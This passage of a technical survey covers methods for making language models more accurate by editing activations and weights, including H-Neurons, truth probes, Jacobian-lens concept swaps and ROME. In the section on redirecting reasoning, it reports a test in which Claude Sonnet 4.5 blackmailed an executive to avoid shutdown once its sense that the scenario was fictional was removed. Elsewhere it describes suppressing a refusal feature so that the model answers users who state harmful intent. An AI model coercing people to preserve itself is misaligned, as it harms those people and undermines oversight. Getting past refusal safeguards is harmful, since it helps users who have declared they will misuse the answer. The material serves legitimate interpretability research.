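No one would run a model at such strengths, since it could hardly take the question into account, but the experiment shows that a stronger push towards abstaining won't stop the false answers. This may be because the abstaining components shift the margin for all kinds of questions, so amplifying them is much like telling the model to be more cautious about everything. When these components were removed, the margin still separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well as before (the AUROC fell by 0.03 on average), whereas removing the committing components lowered the AUROC by 0.17.

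Reading the circuit worked much better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the individual contributions of the circuit's components, which carry more information than their sum. The network estimates the probability that a question is answerable, and the system abstains if the estimate is too low. This policy made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than using the model's own margin, and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on random components from outside the circuit averaged about 69%, no better than using the margin alone. MERA, an existing steering method with calibrated abstention, averaged 61%.

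On two datasets that the policy hadn't seen in training, its advantage over the margin shrank to 6.9 points. The policy also needs labelled examples, and it monitors the model's activations without editing them. (CASAL and RLFR, covered in the section on training, use internal signals to train the model itself.) The accuracy figures cover only the decision whether to answer, and the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as placing the Golden Gate Bridge in Nevada.

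### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons that predict wrong answers of that kind. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. For the tokens that state the answer, they measured each neuron's share of its MLP's output:

contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the whole MLP's output vector

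They then trained a linear classifier to recognise wrong answers from these contributions, using a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons, which made up between 1 and 35 in every 100,000 of a model's neurons.

They worked fairly well as detectors. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier correctly classified 83.6% of trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of random neurons. It usually also worked on biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist, although in Llama 3.1 8B it scored only 43.1% on the latter, worse than the random neurons.

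To test what H-Neurons do, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, dropped correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful requests. Compliance rose modestly, by roughly three percentage points for each unit increase in the factor in the smaller models and by less in the larger ones. The study compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detecting hallucinations but not for these edits.

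It also doesn't report whether suppressing H-Neurons makes factual answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on trivia with the neurons suppressed and used it to help set the penalty that determines how many neurons the classifier keeps, but they don't give the results. They say that simple suppression isn't enough, and that reducing hallucination has to be balanced against helpfulness. These goals conflict in one of their tests, which treats following a passage that contradicts the model's own knowledge as a fault. A model that answers from a company's latest documents needs to follow such passages.

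Two later studies do report the effect on accuracy, and neither found an improvement. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) set H-Neurons to zero in three models and tested the models on six subjects, from trivia to law and computer code. The rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, a change well within chance. Detection was also less general than it had seemed. In five models, classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on the others. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones. Some of these tasks, such as spotting vulnerable code, stretch the meaning of hallucination, since any wrong answer counts as one.

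Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels. Zeroing the nine neurons they found lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the H-Neurons. The researchers take this difference as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect, but the effect isn't useful. Their scoring counts refusals as wrong, so the lost answers could be new errors or abstentions.

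They also explain why the edit does so little. In three versions of the experiment, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier hadn't selected. When several neurons carry the same signal, a classifier that is penalized for each neuron it uses selects one more or less arbitrarily. The choice doesn't matter for detection, but editing one neuron leaves the others still carrying the signal. Refitting the classifier on resampled data gave sets of neurons that overlapped by only 45% to 69%.

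### Neurons behind fake citations

Invented references are a good test case because anyone can check them. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models list computer science papers from memory, then checked about 108,000 references against a public database and web searches. The models made the most mistakes with author names. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them.

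The researchers searched Qwen2.5 32B for neurons linked to each part of a reference separately. Their method is less likely to select neurons arbitrarily than the one in *H-Neurons*, because the classifier's penalty lets it keep correlated neurons together and because they repeated the fit on 20 random half-samples, keeping only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of them. This left 30 to 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons for each part. When they shuffled the labels, no neurons were selected.

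They then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or by 4 and had the model write new references. The table shows the percentage of references in which each part was correct.

| Part | No edit | Its neurons × 0 | Random neurons × 0 | Its neurons × 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
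| Journal or conference | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Suppressing the neurons raised the accuracy of titles and authors by about six percentage points each, made almost no difference to DOIs, and made years and journals worse. It did better than suppressing random neurons for four of the five parts (p = 0.062), but much of that advantage came from the damage done by the random edits. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is six or seven references, which could easily be luck. Suppressing the author neurons also lowered the accuracy of titles from 76.3% to 69.1%.

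Some of the errors in the last column may come from general damage caused by such a large change, rather than from the specific role of these neurons. Amplifying the title neurons ruined the whole reference, leaving no correct list of authors, and the study did not multiply random neurons by 4 for comparison.

The experiment is more informative than the others in one respect, because the model had to fill in every part of each reference and so couldn't improve its score by abstaining. If the gains for titles and authors are real, they are new correct answers, although the model may just have chosen better-known papers. In practice, checking references against the database the researchers used is a more dependable remedy than the edit.

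### Inference-Time Intervention and its successors

Attempts to steer models towards the truth go back at least to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which used Meta's LLaMA 7B and two chat models built from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. The method starts with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

1. Give the model each question with a true or a false answer, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
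2. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best head in LLaMA was right 83.3% of the time, while many others were no better than chance.
3. Keep the best 48 heads.
4. For every new token, add α σ θ to the output of each of these heads. θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength.

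A random direction made almost no difference. The truth direction raised every score in the table, by varying amounts. Replies such as "I have no comment" count as truthful, so the benchmark's main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. The last column shows the informative share, which is the main score divided by the truthful score.

| Model | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) | True option ranked first (%) | Informative share (%) |
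| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 97 → 94 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 99 → 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 93 → 84 |

Vicuna gained 33 points in truthfulness but only 22.5 in the combined score, so about a third of its truthfulness gain was offset by less informative answers. Almost none of Alpaca's gain was offset in this way. In the multiple-choice version, where the model ranks ready-made answers, all three models gained only three to six points. The edit apparently changed what the models wrote far more than which answer they rated most likely.

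The edit also made Vicuna much worse at predicting ordinary web text, roughly doubling its perplexity. With only 5% of the questions available to work with, putting examples in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the edit. Using both gave 51.4%.

The original method adds the same vectors whatever the question, but later versions adapt them. In *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (March 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues choose the attention heads separately for each question and adjust the steering vector to suit it. On TruthfulQA, they improve on earlier methods by up to 13.2% in MC1, a multiple-choice score for ranking the single correct answer first, and they report good results on two sets of ordinary factual questions. Choosing by question makes sense, given how poorly H-Neurons carry over from one subject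 to another. But a multiple-choice score doesn't show whether the model would give the right answer in its own words, give a different one or decline.

### New correct answers or more refusals

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and three different edits each reduce its wrong answers from 40 to 25. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | "Truthful" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
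| Unedited | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Edit A | 65 | 25 | 10 | 75 |
| Edit B | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Edit C | 40 | 25 | 35 | 75 |

All three edits get the same truthfulness score. Edit A produces new correct answers. Edit B replaces errors with abstentions, which is useful in medicine or law, where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Edit C also discards ten correct answers, so it may not be worth using.

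Amplifying the "unknown" feature or the abstaining components works like edit C. The best evidence for anything like edit A comes from Alpaca, whose answers remained informative as they became more truthful. But TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so a model can often answer them truthfully by rejecting a popular belief, without recalling an obscure fact. Better results on TruthfulQA don't show that a model will make fewer mistakes about dates, doses or court cases.

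An edit is most likely to produce new correct answers on questions that a model gets right only some of the time, since the model evidently has some access to the fact. Gao and colleagues excluded these questions when selecting H-Neurons, as did Cavus and colleagues, because they wanted clear examples of right and wrong answers. This improves detection, but it means neither group looked for the difference between using a stored fact and failing to use it. Researchers could do so by asking a model the same question many times, comparing the activations behind its right and wrong answers, and building a steering vector from the difference.

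### Long answers

All these results come from short answers or short lists, and there are good reasons to doubt they carry over to an essay or a medical summary. The commit-abstain margin describes a single decision at the first token, whereas a biography requires a similar decision for every date and place. If each of 20 independent claims has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%.

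Accuracy also falls as a model writes more. Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most reliable. When they asked Qwen3 30B for 15 references instead of 5, the share of correct titles fell from 55.2% to 34.4%. An edit tuned on first answers might therefore be too weak for later ones. A stronger edit could make the text repetitive, and the model might return to its usual behaviour partway through, as some steered models do.

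A test of long answers has to split each answer into separate claims and count how many are right, wrong or explicitly left open. The number of correct claims matters as much as the percentage that are correct, because an edit can raise the percentage by making the model write less. Written reasoning is harder to test because a false intermediate step may or may not affect the conclusion. The next section covers truth directions in written reasoning.

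### Facts the model never learned

Steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, because it only strengthens or weakens directions that the network already uses. If nothing in the weights connects Wilson Brown to a birthplace, amplifying the "known" feature makes the model answer anyway, so it makes up a birthplace. An editor who knows the answer could push the model towards it, as with "California" for the bridge, but would have to do so for each question, and putting the answer in the prompt is easier.

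It is therefore worth checking whether the model has the fact before choosing a remedy. The simplest way is to ask the question many times, in several wordings and with some randomness in the replies. If the right answer appears clearly more often than chance, the model probably has the fact, and better prompting or steering may bring it out more reliably. A model guessing at random among the 50 states would say "California" about once in 50 attempts. If the right answer never appears, the model should abstain or look the fact up in a document or a search engine. The alternative is to add the fact to the weights.

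## Changing the steps of a model's reasoning

A model can have every fact it needs and still answer wrongly because it makes a mistake at an intermediate step. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state where the Golden Gate Bridge stands, and it answers "Carson City". That is the capital of Nevada, so the model got the state wrong but matched the capital to that state correctly. "Nevada" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so to correct the mistake while the model runs, an editor has to find the representation of Nevada in the activations and replace it with that of California before the model retrieves the capital.

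### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a method for finding such unspoken steps called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, the lens links every token in the model's vocabulary to a direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later in the text.

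An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's final matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network. Earlier layers represent concepts along different directions, so the logit lens often produces gibberish there. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers do:

1. Take a text, and measure how a very small change to each number in the stream at one layer would change the stream at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The grid of these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian.
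2. Average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts. Call the result J.
3. Multiply the model's final matrix, W, by J. Each row of WJ is the direction for one token.

A push can make "spider" more likely in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence. Averaging over many unrelated texts keeps the pushes that make "spider" more likely across them.

A researcher reads an activation by multiplying it by J, applying the usual rescaling and the final matrix, and ranking the tokens by score. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, tries this on Google's Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" appear in layer 25. The logit lens doesn't show "spider" until after layer 26. In general, J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of a network, and in the last few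 layers they mainly show the word the model is about to write. An editor who wants to change an intermediate step therefore has to work in the layers between.

The lens needs no labelled examples and no trained dictionary. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, describes building a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. Anthropic's tests suggest that a lens built from ten texts works almost as well as one built from 1,000.

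The directions also steer the models' output as the theory predicts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested them in 19 language models of up to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the network made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The dot product between two words' directions predicted fairly well how adding one would change the other word's score, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, so an editor can estimate some side effects before making an edit.

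### Swapping one concept for another

Adding "California" to the stream would leave "Nevada" in place, so the model would have both. A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of the two concepts and changes nothing else:

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The columns of V are the directions for the source word, v_s, and the target word, v_t. The list c contains the amount of each direction in the activation h. The editor finds c by multiplying h by the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the amounts that come closest to rebuilding h.

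Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0) stands for "spider", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "ant" and h = (3, 1, 2). Only v_t has a second entry, so the amount of "ant" must be 1/0.8 = 1.25. That contributes 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 to the first entry, and "spider" has to supply the remaining 2.25. So c = (2.25, 1.25), and swapping the amounts gives

1.25 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.25 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 0)

Both directions are zero in the third entry, so that entry of h stays at 2 and h′ = (2.6, 1.8, 2). Taking the dot product of h with each direction would have given amounts of 3 and 2.6, counting the overlap between the directions twice.

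The swap leaves the activation's length unchanged at 3.74, as it does whenever the two directions have the same length. Such a swap therefore doesn't weaken the rest of the stream, whereas adding a large vector does.

The swap changes the activation by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), where c_s and c_t are the amounts of the source and target concepts in the activation. Here c_s − c_t is exactly 1. If the activation contains little of either concept, the difference is close to zero and the swap barely changes the activation.

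Anthropic's researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers "8", but when they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position in the middle layers, it answered "6". They also changed the model's plan for a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also altered the word before the rhyme.

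A larger test used 50 two-step questions and swapped the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the right one for the new concept. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could also work because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the one for "ant" a little of "6", in which case the researchers would just be replacing the answer. To check, they swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. The outside reviewer finds this convincing, but also reports that in Qwen, for some of the prompts examined, swapping the answer worked about as well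 as swapping the intermediate concept. A question that appears to require two steps may therefore not involve two steps in every model.

The J-lens directions also carry most of a concept's causal effect. The researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this representation into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-lens directions at later layers. An editor who has built a direction from labelled examples could therefore discard most of it and lose little of its effect on the answer.

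### Why swaps fail

A model can use the same concept for many purposes, and a dependable edit should work for all of them. Replacing "France" with "China" inside Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". But in tests of 16 such functions on countries, months, animals and number words, swapping concepts produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101, or just over half.

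Failures were most common when the original concept was weakly present in the J-lens directions, as the formula predicts. Swaps worked most reliably for country names, which were strongly present, and badly for number words, which were weakly present. A double-strength swap partly makes up for a small difference between the amounts of the two concepts. In the worked example, it would give (2.2, 2.6, 2), which leaves only 0.25 of "spider" and raises "ant" to 3.25, more than the activation originally contained of either.

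A model can also represent a concept strongly without using that copy of it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
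| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but only the answers in the top three rows depended on it. The researchers call the other tasks automatic. Breaking lines at a regular width is another automatic task. The model must keep some count of characters to do it, but changing the count in the J-lens directions from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When someone asked for the count, the same edit changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

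Nobody can yet predict reliably which tasks are automatic. Replacing "Nevada" might correct the model's answer about the capital, but the model might still write about the desert around the bridge. Tests of a swap should therefore have the model continue ordinary text as well as answer direct questions.

The model's vocabulary also limits the method, because the lens has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two entries, "prompt" and "injection". Many models split numbers into digits, so "22" may have no direction of its own even if the model represents it as one quantity. Anthropic has extended the lens to phrases but expects that better versions are possible. A list of words also doesn't show how concepts relate. If the lens shows "Nevada", "California" and "border", an editor can't tell which state the model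 has placed on which side.

According to the outside review, errors in the directions matter more for editing than for reading. If a direction captures only part of a concept, removing it leaves the rest of the concept in place. An editor may then compensate with a stronger edit, which also amplifies the part of the direction unrelated to the concept.

### Redirecting reasoning and making it true

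Each successful edit in these experiments made the model give a wrong answer, such as Beijing for the capital of France or a number other than eight for a spider's legs. The experiments show that the model uses a particular concept at a particular step, and the formula works the same way whether the new concept is right or wrong. To correct an answer, the editor has to specify which step is wrong, what should replace it, and when to apply the swap.

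Putting the right fact in the prompt is usually easier, as it is with steering towards a known answer. The swap is more useful for diagnosis. If replacing "Nevada" with "California" makes the faulty model answer "Sacramento", its second step works, and the editor can concentrate on how it identifies the state. If the answer becomes "Los Angeles", the second step needs fixing too.

Changing a step can replace a true judgement with a false one and make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an invented scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. The lens shows "fake" and "fictional" while the model is still reading the scenario, and in the original test it never attempts blackmail. With the directions for those words removed, it sometimes did, no longer acting on a correct assessment of its situation. The outside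 review is cautious about the cause, because removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fictional" in its response, which can affect what it does next.

An editor who doesn't know the right answer needs something more general, such as a direction that represents truth. Pushing the model's internal state along that direction might move any mistaken step towards the right one.

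### How far truth directions generalise

Researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones, but the directions change with the type of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The simplest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France." Others added a negation, joined two facts, gave the number of cities in a list that belong to a country, or gave the result of a sum.

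In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified nearly every negated statement, so it was probably detecting whether the city and country match. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds well. Choosing an early layer because the probe scored well there would give a direction that pushed "Paris is not in Australia" the wrong way.

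Probes did worse on statements that need several steps. A probe trained to judge a count over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Problems with more steps also make longer statements, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the extra steps from the effect of length.

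The direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When the researchers asked the model whether the statement was correct, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one. Anyone using such a direction to edit a model would need to build it from prompts like those the model receives in use.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found wider generalisation in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one kind of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the others. The same probes were close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did no better when the model was told to play a dishonest person, so that true statements were the unexpected ones. But a single probe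 trained on all these cases together did well on each of them.

This helps explain why earlier results disagreed. Ying and colleagues cite *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which activations barely vary. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Weighting each dimension by its variance raises the similarity to 0.98, which is more accurate because probes using these directions would give almost the same readings. This weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared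 with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Probes that agree are useful for monitoring, but steering with the general direction didn't work. Ying and colleagues tested it in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

gap = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The directions for particular kinds of truth raised the gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are small. If the wrong answer is twice as likely as the right one, raising the gap by 0.05 improves the ratio of right to wrong from 0.50 to about 0.53, so the wrong answer is still more likely. The benefit was largest on questions the model already answered correctly and with confidence, and smallest on those it was getting wrong.

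The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrower ones, with only the narrower ones affecting what the model writes. The general direction also drew on examples of flattery, which may have made it less effective on factual questions. In either case, the direction that best detects truth is not necessarily the best one for steering the model. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector did change what models wrote, but by getting them to state information they already had.

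### Removing an obstacle to the right answer

The same kind of edit can have a large effect on accuracy when something is stopping the model from using a correct answer. In November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions that researchers at Anthropic gave it. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

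The activations suggest that the model had not lost track of which answer was right. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. Some attention heads normally use this feature to copy the letter of the right option to the end of the prompt. With the harmful sentence in place, these heads often attended to the wrong option instead.

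The researchers traced the problem to a feature that is active when Claude refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the attention heads involved, this feature combined with features that detect harm and reduced attention to the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only where it influences what certain middle-layer heads attend to had the same result.

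Strengthening the harm-detection feature on the wrong answer, so that the model treated that option as the more harmful one, raised accuracy to 81%. Weakening the feature on the right answer didn't reliably work. The researchers think evidence of harm may build up over many layers, which would make it harder to remove at any one of them.

The edit improves accuracy without the editor having to supply any answers. But the model could already answer every question, so the result gives no reason to expect a similar gain on questions it can't answer. The edit also stops the model from withholding information from people who have said they would misuse it. Most developers would want to keep that safety behaviour, though they would prefer the model to refuse openly instead of giving a wrong answer. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism when users describe medical symptoms or ask for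 a fake invoice, so anyone who suppresses the feature should check refusals well beyond multiple-choice questions.

### Steering written reasoning

The reasoning steps discussed so far are ones the model doesn't write down. Thinking models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, do much of their work in text, so they depend less on the J-lens directions. When Anthropic's researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell, nearly to zero in the strongest version of this removal. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, probably because it could reread its intermediate results. For a similar reason, as noted earlier, changing a single written step rarely alters the final answer.

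Editors of thinking models therefore usually try to change how the model works through a problem. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 reasoning chains from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 more often expressed uncertainty, tested ideas with examples, and backtracked to earlier steps. The researchers built vectors for such behaviours in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and used them to make expressions of uncertainty and backtracking more or less common.

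*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested whether a vector for backtracking simply promotes the words that announce a change of mind. The researchers took a vector from a base model, which had no training in reasoning, and added it to the thinking model built from that base model. The vector made the thinking model backtrack without directly promoting those words. Vectors from later layers did promote them, but were less effective at causing backtracking. The thinking model seems to have repurposed a direction that already existed in the base model.

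*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) goes further and argues that training mainly teaches a model when to use each kind of step. The researchers trained a vector for each kind in the base model. They then let the base model write the text, while features in the thinking model determined when to apply each vector. They score this hybrid by how much of the difference in accuracy it recovers:

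gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

In an invented example, the base model gets 50% of questions right, the thinking model 80% and the hybrid 74%, so the hybrid recovers 0.8 of the gap. A high score would show that the base model can carry out the steps when something prompts it to. Someone would still have to train the thinking model and run it to determine when each step should happen, so the hybrid wouldn't be a cheap substitute. The vectors are also trained on the thinking model's own next words, so they may carry over some of its content as well as its reasoning patterns.

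Steering a model briefly at the start of its answer may be enough to make it reason step by step. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steers one reasoning feature only while the model generates its first token. The study compares this with asking the model to reason step by step, and records both accuracy and the number of tokens. Both matter because an edit that raises accuracy by one percentage point but triples the length of every answer may not be worthwhile.

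*ChainSearch* cites two studies in which steering models away from excessive reflection and repeated changes of approach raised accuracy: *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). This may be because a model that keeps reconsidering can abandon a right answer or run out of space before it finishes. The same edit could reduce accuracy on problems where the first attempt is usually wrong, so anyone using it should test easy and hard problems separately.

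These edits improve accuracy indirectly, by changing a habit. *ChainSearch* tried to improve it directly. It trained a very small model (3 million parameters) to solve number puzzles by combining numbers until it reached a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. This made it possible to label every step exactly. With 2, 3 and 10 left and a target of 16, for example, multiplying 2 by 3 keeps the target within reach, but adding them leaves 5 and 10, which can't make 16.

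Linear probes on the activations could predict whether the model would reach the right answer. They did better than chance early in the chain of reasoning, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then steered the model's attention heads with directions from three sources and compared its results on 256 puzzles with and without steering.

| Source of the direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
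| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Training to make the right answer more likely | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, applied to all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. Changing the layer, strength or position didn't produce a consistent gain either, and steering at every step mostly spoiled more answers. The failure of the trained direction is the most informative result, because the researchers had optimised that direction for the outcome they wanted. A likely explanation is that "this is going well" is an assessment of the numbers already in the text, and strengthening it doesn't indicate which two numbers to combine next. Results from a model this small, trained on one kind of puzzle, can't establish what would happen in a large one. But the small model is a favourable setting for finding such a direction, since the researchers controlled its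 training and could test far more combinations than would be practical in a large model.

The probe's reading may be more useful than an edit based on it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which *ChainSearch* also discusses, uses a probe to stop a thinking model once its intermediate answer looks correct. A developer could also have a model attempt the same problem several times and keep the attempt with the highest reading. However, the AUROC of 0.94 comes from comparing attempts at different problems. The probe would probably do worse at choosing between attempts at the same problem, because it may partly be detecting how easy a problem is.

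## Rewriting facts stored in the weights

Replacing "Nevada" with "California" in the activations corrects only one run of the model. The best-known methods for making such a correction permanent calculate new weights with a formula, without retraining the model.

### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP's output at one position is v = Wk, where k is the list of its neuron activations there and W is the matrix of output weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory that returns a value, v, for each key, k. In the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", attention heads bring information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge". The key at that position then identifies the subject, and the value contains what the layer has stored about it.

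They based this view on tests with 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original stream at the last token of the name, in layer 15 alone, brought back 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. (As Zhang and Nanda later found, noise exaggerates how sharply such effects peak in the middle layers.)

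Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, has three steps.

1. Find the key. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, and average the neuron activations at the name's last token. Call the result k\*.
2. Find the value. Search for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "California" when the MLP outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions for "The Golden Gate Bridge is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as a bridge.
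3. Change W so that k\* returns v\*, with as little effect as possible on the layer's other keys.

The third step has an exact solution. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the other keys, and let Δ be the change to W. The outputs for those keys then change by ΔK. ROME chooses the Δ that minimises the sum of the squares of these changes, subject to

(W + Δ)k\* = v\*

Let r = v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new value and the current output. The condition then becomes Δk\* = r. With C = KKᵀ, each row δ of Δ adds δCδᵀ to the total, and its product with k\* must equal the matching entry of r. At the minimum, Cδᵀ has to be a multiple of k\*, so δᵀ is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*. The condition determines which multiple, and stacking the rows gives

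Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C measures how heavily the layer's keys use each direction, and its inverse shifts the change away from the most heavily used directions. The researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 2). Then r = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and

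Δ = [[−1, 0], [2, 0]]

W + Δ = [[0, 0], [2, 1]]

The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so the edit adds 0.6r to its output, which changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2). If that key belonged to the Hoover Dam, the edit would have overwritten what the layer stored about the dam.

### From ROME to AlphaEdit

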